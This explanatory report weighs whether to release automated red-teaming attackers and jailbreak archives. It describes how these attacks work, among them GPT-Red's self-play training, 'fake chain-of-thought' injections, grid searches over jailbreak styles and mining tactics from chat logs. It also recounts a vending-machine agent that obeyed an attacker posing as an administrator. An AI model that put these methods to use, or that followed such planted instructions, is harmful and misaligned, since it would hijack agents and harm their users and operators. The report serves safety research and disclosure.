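# Misuse risk from publishing automated attacker models and archives of jailbreaks

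## What attacker models, attack generators and jailbreak archives are

Red teaming means deliberately and systematically attacking an AI system to find out where it fails. The attacks can be written by people, by software, or by both together. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company using all three approaches. An attack on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, is mostly text, and language models are good at writing text. So researchers now train language models to attack other language models. They also write programs that search for attacks, and they keep files of the attacks that worked.

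Attacker models, attack generators and jailbreak archives are products of safety work, but they would also be useful to somebody who wants to misuse a model. In July 2026, OpenAI had an attacker model named GPT-Red that got past nearly every model it was tested against. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it found a working attack in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The model under attack was GPT-5.1, which was old by then. A team with such an attacker has to decide what to publish. It could release only a paper, or add the code, the successful attacks, or the attacker itself. Each of these gives strangers something different, and explaining the differences requires some vocabulary.

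### Jailbreaks, injections and how people count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware. In a prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so a model can treat data as instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, also uses "prompt injection" for cases where a user's own message overrides the instructions of the developer whose product they are using.

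NIST classes attacks that get around the restrictions set by a system's owner as "misuse enablement", and notes that the techniques are often common to different models and kinds of misuse. A technique published for one company's model may well work on another's, which is one reason publication is a question for the whole field.

The model under attack is the target model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack works according to a stated judge (often another language model). Counting by attempt and counting by test case can give very different rates. If an attack has a 4% chance of working on each try and the tries are independent, the rate per attempt is 4%. If the attacker gets ten tries at each test case and a single success is enough, the rate per test case is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%.

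An attack's reported success rate can also depend on the judge. In *Rainbow Teaming*, a study of automated attacks, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) at Meta and two British universities collected prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. An automated judge scored the prompts 100% successful against four target models, while human experts put the figure between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. A success rate means very little unless it is reported with the judge and the number of attempts.

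An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was found on. Samvelyan and colleagues found attacks on each of four small models, then tried them on the other three and on GPT-4o. On average the attacks kept about half of their success rate, but the results varied widely. Prompts found on Mistral 7B worked about 1% of the time on Llama 2, while prompts found on Vicuna worked 93% of the time on Mistral. Attacks generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round, which suggests that a collection built against a safer model is both more useful to publish and more worrying.

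### Three things a team might be holding

A jailbreak archive is a collection of attacks that have worked, often with the responses they produced. The collection is fixed, so it loses most of its value against a model once a developer has trained that model to refuse the attacks in it. Older models and copies that nobody updates remain vulnerable.

An attack generator is a program that keeps searching for new attacks. When the developer patches the target, the program's user can run it again. Samvelyan and colleagues did more or less the experiment one would want here. They used their generator to build 15 archives of 100 prompts each against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. Success on the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. Then they reran the search against the patched model, and it climbed back to 39%. So the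 patch hurt the generator badly too, but it left the archive nearly worthless and the generator still working. (This was one small model, and the held-out prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, which probably made them easy to defend against.)

Wallace and colleagues report a similar gap on a 2026 model, GPT-5.6. It withstood every attack in a set that human competitors had written in 2025; the one apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red, attacking live in the same kind of scenario, still succeeded, at a rate below 4%. A real attacker's success rate is hard to predict from that figure. It might be higher, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and not on an unfamiliar attacker's, or lower, because the test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a finished product.

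An attacker model is a language model trained to write jailbreaks or prompt injections against other models. Its skill is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights gets the skill without having to train a model. The saving depends on how much computation the training took, which for GPT-Red was roughly as much as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes Christopher Choquette-Choo of OpenAI as saying that for outsiders, training such an attacker from the idea alone is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". He is not neutral, since he works for OpenAI, but the computing figure supports his claim.

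*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-cost attacker model built at NVIDIA from Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Training raised its average success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, and from 21% to 29% on unseen goals. Withholding the weights of a model like this would probably delay others only briefly, because a competent stranger could train another from the paper.

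The categories overlap. An attack generator may contain a trained attacker model, as in GPT-Red's test set-up, or it may just call an ordinary language model with suitable instructions. In *Red-TTT* (2026), the attacker keeps updating its weights during the attack, learning from each round of replies. Anyone who runs code of that sort is training an attacker model, whether or not one was shared with the code.

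### How an attacker learns, and why it repeats itself

In each round of training, the attacker receives a goal and proposes an attack, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make rewarded attacks more likely. In Padmakumar and colleagues' final version, a badly formatted output gets a reward of −0.2, a correctly formatted attack that fails gets 0, and one that works gets 1. GPT-Red's developers trained the targets at the same time, so that the attacker had to find new attacks whenever the targets' defences improved.

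If success is all that pays, the attacker tends to end up with one trick. Imagine that it knows two, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 55%. Its average reward is highest if it uses the 60% trick every single time, so training pushes it there, and the other trick, a perfectly real hole in the target, drops out of its output. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give roughly this diagnosis and add a reward for novelty. Leaving out two further terms, one that keeps the attacks close to natural language and one that rewards randomness, their attacker maximises

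$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the attack, $y$ is the target's reply and $R(y)$ measures how undesirable that reply is. Each $B_i(x)$ is a novelty score, which is higher the less $x$ resembles earlier attacks in wording or in meaning, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much the score counts. Back in the example, suppose that a fresh trick earns a bonus of 0.2 which fades to nothing with repetition. Once the 60% trick has gone stale it brings in 0.60 on average, while the untried 55% trick brings in 0.75. The attacker switches, and goes on switching as each trick wears out.

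Novelty rewards have not reliably made attackers more varied. Padmakumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning "does not automatically improve diversity", and that adding a diversity reward helped in some runs but made others collapse into very poor attackers. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender narrowed to a small class of attacks. They therefore trained attackers against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. Variety is much of what makes an attacker useful to anyone who has it, because a developer can stop an attacker that relies on one method by fixing one weakness.

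### A grid of ten topics by ten styles

Another way to get variety is quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found in each of many categories, while an ordinary search keeps only the best one overall. Samvelyan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks with a grid of ten topics by ten attack styles.

Ten by ten gives 100 cells, each with room for one prompt. The cell for fraud and misspelling, say, holds the best attack found so far that concerns fraud and relies on misspelt words. The program starts from a set of rough prompts and then repeats these steps:

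1. It takes a prompt at random from the grid, perhaps the one under criminal planning and role play, and chooses another cell as the destination, with a preference for cells whose present occupants are weak. Here the destination is fraud and misspelling.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new topic and the new style. If the result is too close to the original, the program discards it.
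3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. If the destination cell is empty, the new prompt moves in. If it already has an occupant, a judge compares the replies that the two prompts drew, and the prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

Suppose the fraud-and-misspelling cell holds a prompt that once drew a vague answer. A challenger replaces that prompt if it draws a detailed answer, but not if it draws a refusal. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search for 2,000 rounds against two Llama models, which gave each cell up to about 20 challengers on average. About 92 of the 100 prompts in the finished grid worked. The program did worse when they made it improve each cell in isolation, without borrowing from other cells.

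The team now has 100 prompts sorted by topic and style, which serve as both a test set and a jailbreak archive. A developer can run them all on a new model and count how many succeed for each topic and style. If almost all the misspelled prompts fail but seven of the ten role-play prompts succeed, the developer knows to work on role-play. The same sorting lets someone who wants help with fraud find the ten fraud prompts and try them in a few minutes.

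The number of prompts in such a file can be misleading, because a full grid may contain only a handful of ideas. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the step that discards near-copies, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold instead of one per cell, so its archive can hold many more prompts than the grid has cells.

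### What a team can release separately

A finished project of this kind comes apart into at least six pieces.

| Component | What a stranger can do with it alone |
|---|---|
| Written method | Rebuild the system, given enough skill, time and computing power |
| Search code | Look for new attacks on any target that accepts queries, after supplying a language model to do the writing |
| Prompts that worked | Try them immediately, on the original target or on others |
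| Target responses | Check the judge's verdicts, and read whatever harmful material the target produced |
| Judge (a model or a scoring guide) | Re-score the claimed results, or supply the reward for training a new attacker |
| Attacker weights | Generate fresh attacks without paying for the training |

Anyone who wants to check a result needs the target model's responses, because they are hard to judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues had people label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, the labelers agreed with one another only 83% of the time. A reader who has only the prompts and a percentage cannot tell how the doubtful cases were judged. But a response that contains real instructions for something dangerous is harmful in itself, even if the reader never uses a jailbreak.

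The team must also choose a mode of release for each component. Open release lets anyone download it, and nobody can take it back afterwards. Gated release sets a fixed condition for access, such as identifying oneself, accepting terms or passing a check. With on-request release, people write to the team, which decides case by case. A withheld component stays inside the organisation. Six components and four modes make 4,096 possible packages. Most make little sense, but enough are sensible that the team can choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. OpenAI, for example, published a paper on GPT-Red with sample attacks and kept the model in-house.

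### The argument for release and the argument for restriction

Both camps accept that these tools have good and bad uses. Padmakumar and colleagues concede as much in their ethics statement, and still believe that, on balance, access to red-team tools helps developers to build less vulnerable systems. Spelled out in full, an argument for open release needs something like these premises:

1. Other researchers cannot properly check a claimed result, or build on it, without the artifact that produced it.
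2. Defenders gain more from a published attack than malicious users do, because defenders can train against it, filter for it and test for it.
3. Malicious users gain little in any case, since they already have substitutes that work about as well.
4. Partial or gated release would lose much of the value to researchers and defenders.

OpenAI's stated reason for keeping GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys is that this keeps the malicious capabilities it trained into the attacker away from adversaries. In its 2024 post OpenAI had already warned that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse. The corresponding argument for restriction runs:

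1. The artifact has marginal uplift, meaning that it gives a malicious user something beyond the best substitute already available.
2. Malicious users do find published attacks and tools, and do harm with them.
3. Fixes come too late or never, above all for open-weight models, whose developers cannot recall or patch the copies that people have downloaded.
4. Partial or gated release keeps most of the value for researchers and defenders while it cuts the harm.

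The arguments contradict each other on whether malicious users gain anything they lack, and on how much a partial release preserves. On other points both could be right. For example, defenders might gain more in total while some people still come to harm, and then the disagreement is over how to weigh the two. NIST's remark that circumvention techniques are often common across models supports either side, since it means that an attack on one model may work on others and that developers can learn from jailbreaks of other people's models. The answers may also differ by component. A list of old prompts that current models refuse could easily give malicious users nothing new, but we could infer almost nothing from that about the weights of an attacker that cost as much to train as GPT-Red.

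## Release decisions on attacker models and attack generators

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-Red but withheld the model. Whether that was the right decision depends a good deal on where GPT-Red's skill comes from. If most of it comes from the method, anyone who reads the paper can gain the same skill, and withholding the weights protects very little. The paper contains some evidence on this, because OpenAI also ran an ordinary model with the same tools.

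### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, which means that the attacker and a group of defender models learn together by competing. In outline, one round goes like this:

1. The training program picks an everyday task for a defender, such as answering a question from search results. It also picks a place where the attacker may write, perhaps one of those results, and a malicious goal, perhaps leaking a made-up private file.
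2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did, and revises. It can do this many times before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that relies on something a real attacker could not control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender works on its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the task.
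5. The training algorithm updates both models.

A competent lab could build this loop from the paper, but the resources OpenAI used are harder to obtain. OpenAI made many of the scenarios by converting tasks on which it already trains its production models, and it used its own past models as defenders. It also had enough computing power for a production-scale run. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the researchers had been working on the project for more than a year. They could also draw on earlier experience. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a previous red-teamer, also built with reinforcement learning, that the company used on its browser agent.

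### How much of the skill is in the weights

GPT-Red's 84%, against 13% for human red-teamers, comes from scenarios that people had attacked in a 2025 competition. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written prompt injections and had GPT-Red and plain GPT-5.5 write new ones for the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it first, but when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, it did much better than the humans, and GPT-Red did better still.

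So both rehearsal and training contributed to the 84%. Anyone with access to a target can reproduce the rehearsal by wrapping a good language model in a fairly simple program. Only the improvement from training is confined to OpenAI's private weights.

Another of OpenAI's experiments gives a better idea of what the training added. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, three times each. On the easy scenarios they kept pace with each other. Then GPT-5.5 stalled, while GPT-Red went on finding attacks that worked. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a leaked GPT-Red would add little against a badly defended product, which an ordinary model can already break, and quite a lot against a well-defended one. (Ten scenarios is not many, and they were OpenAI's own.)

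GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a product in daily use, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do real work, had installed the machine. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator to the real agent. It got the agent to mark an expensive item down to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities to Andon Labs.

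GPT-Red's range is narrower than these results might suggest. MIT Technology Review reports that it is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily, or at attacks hidden in images. Wallace and colleagues add that it was trained less on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Someone who stole GPT-Red would mainly have a tool for hijacking other people's AI agents, and it would probably be less useful for extracting weapons recipes from a chatbot.

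### OpenAI's reason for keeping the model

OpenAI built GPT-Red to harden its own products and reports large gains. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out the week before the announcement. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports in its announcement that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those typed straight into the chat) still get through. This figure is probably much lower because the MIT Technology Review figures cover only the strongest attacks.

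In more demanding tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole kinds of task from training, including agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. That is a big improvement on its predecessors, but someone with a strong attacker model could still find many attacks that work.

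OpenAI says it is keeping GPT-Red in-house to keep the malicious skills trained into it away from adversaries. The Next Web reported this as OpenAI claiming the model is "too dangerous to let anyone else near it", but the wording is the outlet's. OpenAI could have argued more specifically that releasing GPT-Red on the day it was announced would have given outsiders a working tool against almost everything the company had sold before that month. At that time, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it had faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and many products presumably still ran on those models.

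This more specific argument weakens as customers move to newer models, but it would not disappear, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how well GPT-Red works against other companies' models, and OpenAI cannot patch those. The company set no date or condition for reconsidering in its announcement.

OpenAI published a fair number of example attacks. The paper's appendix prints eight picked at random, each with responses from an older model and GPT-5.6, and several more from tests of whether a model obeys its developer over its user. It also explains a family of attacks called "fake chain-of-thought", in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning notes so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. OpenAI's announcement says these attacks succeed more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. Publishing them therefore added little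 risk for OpenAI's newest model, but it exposed developers still building on GPT-5.1 to new attacks even as it warned them.

OpenAI may have given away little by disclosing GPT-Red's attack, since other people had the same idea. After MIT Technology Review ran its story, an unconnected team got in touch to say that it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. That attack was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack first, and has amended its paper to acknowledge the other work. Either way, secrecy would not have kept this family of attacks out of circulation for long. But one rediscovery is weak evidence that others would find the rest of GPT-Red's attacks, especially those that ordinary models fail to find.

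### What outsiders cannot do without GPT-Red

One objection to OpenAI's choice is that nobody else can check the results or use GPT-Red to test their own systems.

Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 themselves to test how well it resists. But they can't repeat the 84% experiment, because OpenAI ran it on an internal copy of the competition with an attacker that only OpenAI has. They also can't find out whether GPT-5.6 has become hard to attack in general or mostly hard for GPT-Red to attack.

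*PIPETTE* (2026) illustrates what people can do when they can run the attackers. It tested a belief behind the whole GPT-Red programme, that a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender, and concluded that success in red teaming does not always carry over to the defender. It used two attackers that other researchers had published, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each attacked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 pairs of tasks. PISmith succeeded about 69% of the time and RL-Hammer about 33%. The researchers then trained defenders on each attacker's output and tested them on 40 pairs of tasks from a different benchmark, under three other kinds of attack.

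Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI got a more encouraging result when they compared defenders trained against self-play attackers with defenders trained against attackers that never learned. The self-play defenders improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The two findings are compatible. A 4-billion-parameter model may learn less from good attacks than a large one does, or the difference may be that OpenAI's attackers kept adapting to the defender while RL-Hammer and PISmith produced a fixed set of attacks. Someone with access to GPT-Red could find out which, but other researchers have to work with small models and guess.

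Outsiders can also reproduce the loss of variety in attacks on a small budget, but they cannot check the remedy at OpenAI's scale. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an open-weight attacker and an open-weight defender against each other. After 24 updates to the attacker, the variety of its attacks on any one harmful request had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its level before training in each of three runs, even as the attacks became more successful. Wallace and colleagues' remedy for this narrowing was to use many defenders. They support it with an experiment on nine defenders, in which attacks found on one did not always work on the others, and with their own reading of the attacks.

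Andon Labs had its product tested because OpenAI chose to attack it, and OpenAI could do the same for other developers without giving anyone GPT-Red's weights. OpenAI also has some experience of vetting users. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August 2026, a month after the GPT-Red announcement, the company offered approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had made more willing to help with authorised research into software vulnerabilities. The risks are not identical, because GPT-5.6-Cyber looks for vulnerabilities in software and GPT-Red looks for them in AI agents. Still, OpenAI evidently thinks it can give some offensive tools to selected outsiders.

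### Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming, the search over a grid of topics and attack styles, dates from 2024, and the models it attacked were far weaker than today's. Its developers at Meta, University College London and Oxford released different parts of their work than OpenAI did. They had no specially trained attacker to withhold, because an ordinary Llama 2 model rewrote the attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues published pseudocode for the whole search, the lists of topics and styles, the settings and the judge's full instructions. They withheld the code, the finished archives and the mutation prompts, which tell the rewriting model how to turn one attack into another.

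The researchers gave their reasons in the checklist that NeurIPS requires. They wrote that any jailbreak dataset has "a small but non-negligible misuse potential", so they would withhold the code and data "for now" while they assessed the risks. In another answer, they also mentioned legal concerns. But they told reviewers that other researchers with enough resources could easily reproduce the work. Both statements can be true only if the people they were worried about lack the resources or skill to reproduce it.

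Samvelyan and colleagues argue that a malicious user would be less likely to choose their search method because it takes a lot of computing and fills a grid instead of looking for a way to get one particular answer. Their own results weaken the second reason, since the search can apparently be aimed at a chosen goal with some success. When they tried it on 100 specific harmful requests from a public benchmark, it found working prompts for 41 of them according to one automated judge, or 7 according to a stricter one. A rival method, given the same rewriting model, managed 11 and 1.

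The argument covers only the generator, because someone who downloads a finished archive has no computing to pay for and can look up the topic they want. If the argument supports releasing anything, it supports releasing the code before the prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld both, except for a number of examples. The paper prints some, and its December 2024 version directs readers to the project's website for more.

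Others rebuilt Meta's system fairly quickly. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, June 2024) appeared about six months before NeurIPS and added a memory of earlier attempts to guide the rewriting. It reports that 74% of the prompts in its archive worked, 20% more than the baseline. *RainbowPlus*, the 2025 variant that keeps every good prompt, came with open code. Anyone who wanted a program of this type could therefore get one within about a year, whatever Meta did with the original.

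The rebuilding also shows a drawback of withholding code. The baseline in *Ruby Teaming* scored either 54% or about 62%, depending on whether "20%" means percentage points or a relative improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues had reported about 92% for their own version against two Llama models. Different set-ups may explain the gap, or the rebuilt version may have been worse, perhaps because it lacked the original mutation prompts. With the original code, a few hours of work would probably have settled the question. Without it, a reader cannot tell how much of Ruby Teaming's improvement is an improvement over the original method.

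### Curiosity-driven red teaming

In 2024, Hong and colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab published the training code for their curiosity-driven attacker, which earns extra reward for novelty. MIT CSAIL reports that the method covered a wider range of inputs than other automated methods and drew toxic replies from a chatbot that human experts had fitted with safeguards.

The researchers described the method as a quality check. Hong complained that every model has to go through a long period of red teaming, which will not be sustainable for models that developers keep updating. In MIT's *A faster, better way to prevent an AI chatbot from giving toxic responses*, his colleague Pulkit Agrawal recommends the method to anyone who is about to release a model and worries about how it will behave. That advice makes sense only if all of them can get the tool. The risk was also modest by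 present standards. The attacks mostly drew out offensive text rather than causing harms such as file theft, and a user still had to train the attacker.

OpenAI in 2026 and the MIT team in 2024 could therefore both have made the right release decision. An attacker that provokes rude answers from a small chatbot differs from one that robs a working vending machine in the damage it can do and in how much someone else would have to spend to build a similar one.

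### Attackers that need no training

For attackers in the price range between those two, withholding weights may soon matter less, because programs that involve no training are catching up with trained attackers. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, an ordinary language-model agent that keeps a memory of which prompt injections worked and uses it against new targets. PISmith, by comparison, needs a separately trained attacker for each target. PIMiner succeeded 53% of the time against GPT-5-nano, compared with 38% for PISmith, but did slightly worse than PISmith on GPT-4o-mini (73% to 78%) and much worse on GPT-4.1-nano (63% to 81%). All three targets are small, cheap models. On hard targets, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 suggests that training still helps.

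Systems of this kind store their attack skill in a text file. In *RedEvoAgent* (2026), for example, the agent has a set of existing attack tools and writes itself a document about which tools to try first and which strategies to follow, revising it after each batch of experience. The document made the agent's attacks more effective while it called fewer tools, and it still worked when the researchers moved it to a different attacker model. Such a file does not fit neatly into any of the six components listed earlier. It is not an archive, because its advice applies to attacks that nobody has written yet, and it has no weights. But it is a few pages long and trivial to copy, and it gives anyone who copies it experience they would otherwise have to build up themselves.

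The developers of MemoAttack, another attacker that learns from a stored memory, treat that memory as sensitive, which seems right. If the memory holds most of what the system has learned, publishing the code but not the memory withholds roughly what OpenAI withheld by not releasing GPT-Red's weights. Outsiders could still use the code to build a new memory, but this would take many queries to a target, and the target's owner may notice them.

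Some agents develop attacks from published research. AutoRedTeamer (2025) includes an agent that reads recent papers on attacks and turns them into new tools for its own use, and Jailbreak Foundry (2026) similarly automates turning papers into running code. *Claudini* (2026) uses a coding agent to invent new attack algorithms, starting from published ones. Its team released the new algorithms and the code for evaluating them. Developing these attacks requires access to a model's internals, so people can do it only on open-weight models, though some of the attacks then transfer to other models.

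Teams have usually treated the written method for an attack as harmless and published it, because turning it into a working attack took skill and time. An agent that can do this with little human effort reduces the difference between publishing a method and publishing the code.

### Partial releases and open toolkits

Few teams have anything like GPT-Red, and most recent release decisions are less drastic. One group built its attacker on a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing word by word. The group contacted the model providers first to give them a head start, then released its code but withheld the prompts the attacker had produced. Releasing only the code makes sense if one thinks that lazy or unskilled people would use the prompts, while those able to run the code are mostly researchers. It offers less protection against a skilled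 attacker, who can use the code to produce new prompts.

Padmakumar and colleagues, whose low-cost NVIDIA attacker appeared in April 2026, lean towards openness. Since others could train a similar attacker from the paper, the decision whether to release the weights matters less than OpenAI's did.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) is probably more typical. The researchers supply the code for their red-teaming loop as supplementary material and report their results only in aggregate. In the ethics statement, they note that attack-generation techniques can be misused and recommend releasing such artifacts "in a form consistent with responsible disclosure", but they do not specify that form there. Statements like this show that a team has considered misuse, but they give other teams little help with their own release decisions.

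General testing toolkits are the most openly released of these tools. Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, and garak, now an NVIDIA project, has been public since 2023. Leon Derczynski, who started garak, is a co-author of the NVIDIA attacker paper. Both toolkits are free programs that send large numbers of known attacks to a model and score the replies, and PyRIT can also have one language model attack another over several turns. The reasoning behind them comes from computer security, where defenders have long scanned their own networks with the same tools that intruders use. Anyone can install one in an afternoon, including a company with no red team, so releasing a new attack generator gives people only the capabilities that these toolkits lack.

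The clearest of these decisions side by side:

| Artifact | Date | Released | Withheld | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | July 2026 | Method, results, sample attacks | The model | Keep the malicious skills trained into it away from adversaries |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2024 | Pseudocode, settings, judge instructions, some example prompts | Code, archives, mutation prompts | Misuse potential of jailbreak data, and legal concerns, both still under assessment |
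| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 2024 | Paper and training code | — | Reduce the human effort of testing models before release |
| Loop from *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* | 2026 | Code as supplementary material, aggregate results | — | Reproducibility, with a general call for responsible disclosure |
| PyRIT and garak | 2024 and 2023 | Complete toolkits with source code | — | Let developers find weaknesses in their own systems |

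## Release decisions on archives of successful jailbreaks

Anyone can copy and paste jailbreaks from an archive, but using an attack generator means installing it, paying for computing and waiting for results. This is presumably part of why Rainbow Teaming includes pseudocode for its whole search but omits nearly all the prompts the search found. Many other teams have published their archives, though, and most of them explained why in writing.

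An archive's usefulness to an attacker depends less on its size than on where the attacks came from, which models they worked on, and whether the file includes the models' responses. Size is a poor guide because an entry can be a prompt, a conversation, a small program that rewrites any request, or a training example that contains no attack.

### JailbreakBench

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark with a public archive, to standardise research on jailbreaks. At the time, many published results were impossible to reproduce because researchers had withheld their prompts, kept their code closed or tested commercial models that kept changing.

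For each attack, the archive stores the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict and details such as the number of queries. Every attack is based on one of the same 100 harmful requests, which fall into ten categories such as fraud, malware and privacy. At first the archive covered four attack methods and four target models, the open-weight Vicuna and Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It therefore held at most 1,600 prompts, and fewer distinct ones, because one method puts every request into the same hand-written template. Anyone can download the archive under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

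Chao and colleagues want the archive to grow, so they let people who invent new attacks submit the jailbreak strings that worked, on these models or any others. The website links to the strings beside each attack's score.

JailbreakBench acknowledges that other researchers were reluctant to publish successful jailbreak prompts, and gives several reasons for doing so anyway. The code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could make prompts of their own. A search engine could find most of what the benchmark's 100 harmful requests asked for. Developers could use the prompts to train their models to resist jailbreaks. The team had also shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publication.

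The argument about public code is even stronger in 2026, now that free toolkits run known attacks automatically. But published prompts save an attacker the work of running the code. One of the four methods, GCG, searches for a string of characters that breaks a model's refusals, and on Vicuna the search took about 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens per request. Anyone who downloads the finished string can skip that search. Another method seems to need only two queries per request on Vicuna, but Chao and colleagues note that this count leaves out the work of preparing its template and starting string. The published prompts include the results of that work. The argument also applies only to attacks whose code is public, so OpenAI could hardly rely on it if it posted an archive of GPT-Red's attacks.

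The search-engine argument applies to the answers but not to the prompts. A template that gets a model to answer one harmful request will often work on another, so a collection built around 100 fairly mild requests may help people get answers to worse ones. The argument was also stronger when people mostly asked chatbots for information. A search engine can find an article about phishing, but it won't write the phishing email, and it can't make someone else's AI agent hand over a private file.

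Chao and colleagues are right that developers can train on the strings, and Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 shows how well this can work when the new attacks resemble the old ones. But 1,600 prompts from four methods make a small and narrow training set, and the benchmark's own results show the danger of relying on it. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 80% to 3% but left the hand-written template's success at 90%. The team therefore warns in its documentation against judging a defence by the stored prompts alone. In 2026 the largest developers can generate better attacks themselves. Academics and smaller companies can't, so the public strings are mostly useful to them.

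Telling the companies first seems to have helped. GCG's strings worked on GPT-3.5 47% of the time in the main results. After the release, their success on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, which Chao and colleagues attribute to safety patches. The famous hand-written template already failed on every request to both GPT models, probably for the same reason. Nobody could patch the copies of Vicuna that people had downloaded. This matters little for Vicuna, which is a weak model, but downloaded copies of every open-weight model released since can't be patched either, and some of those models are much more capable.

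The 2024 release looks reasonable, given how weak the models were and how quickly some of the prompts stopped working on models that companies could patch. The standing invitation to submit more is harder to defend. Chao and colleagues gave reasons for publishing a particular set of prompts they had seen, and those reasons may not hold for prompts that strangers submit two years later against a much stronger model. The maintainers say they may check submissions by hand to catch attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successful, but they don't mention rejecting a submission for being too effective.

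### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) started a much bigger collection by searching two public sets of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for ordinary users who had tried to get round a chatbot's refusals without being asked to.

The researchers started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To remove requests that used no tricks, they gave each prompt to a model with light safety training and kept the ones that still drew a harmful reply, which left about 16,850. They read around 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. Then they had GPT-4 go through the whole set, separate each prompt's underlying request from its tricks, and name any new tactics. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers reduced to roughly 5,700 distinct tactics by merging those with similar definitions.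 One example was presenting a harmful request as a joke.

For comparison, 666 well-known jailbreak templates yielded 510 distinct tactics. The chat logs yielded more at least partly because they supplied about 25 times as many prompts, and a typical prompt contained about six tactics in both cases. But the logs do add many rare tricks that researchers had not documented before.

The WildTeaming program generates attacks by giving a language model a harmful request and a few randomly chosen tactics and having it write an attack. It then discards results that have drifted off topic or are no longer harmful. Against GPT-4, it found a working attack for about 80% of requests, roughly the same as PAIR, an older method. It was better than PAIR at finding several different attacks for the same request, scoring 60% to PAIR's 45% on a measure that averages the success rates for finding one, two, three,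 four and five different attacks within 30 tries.

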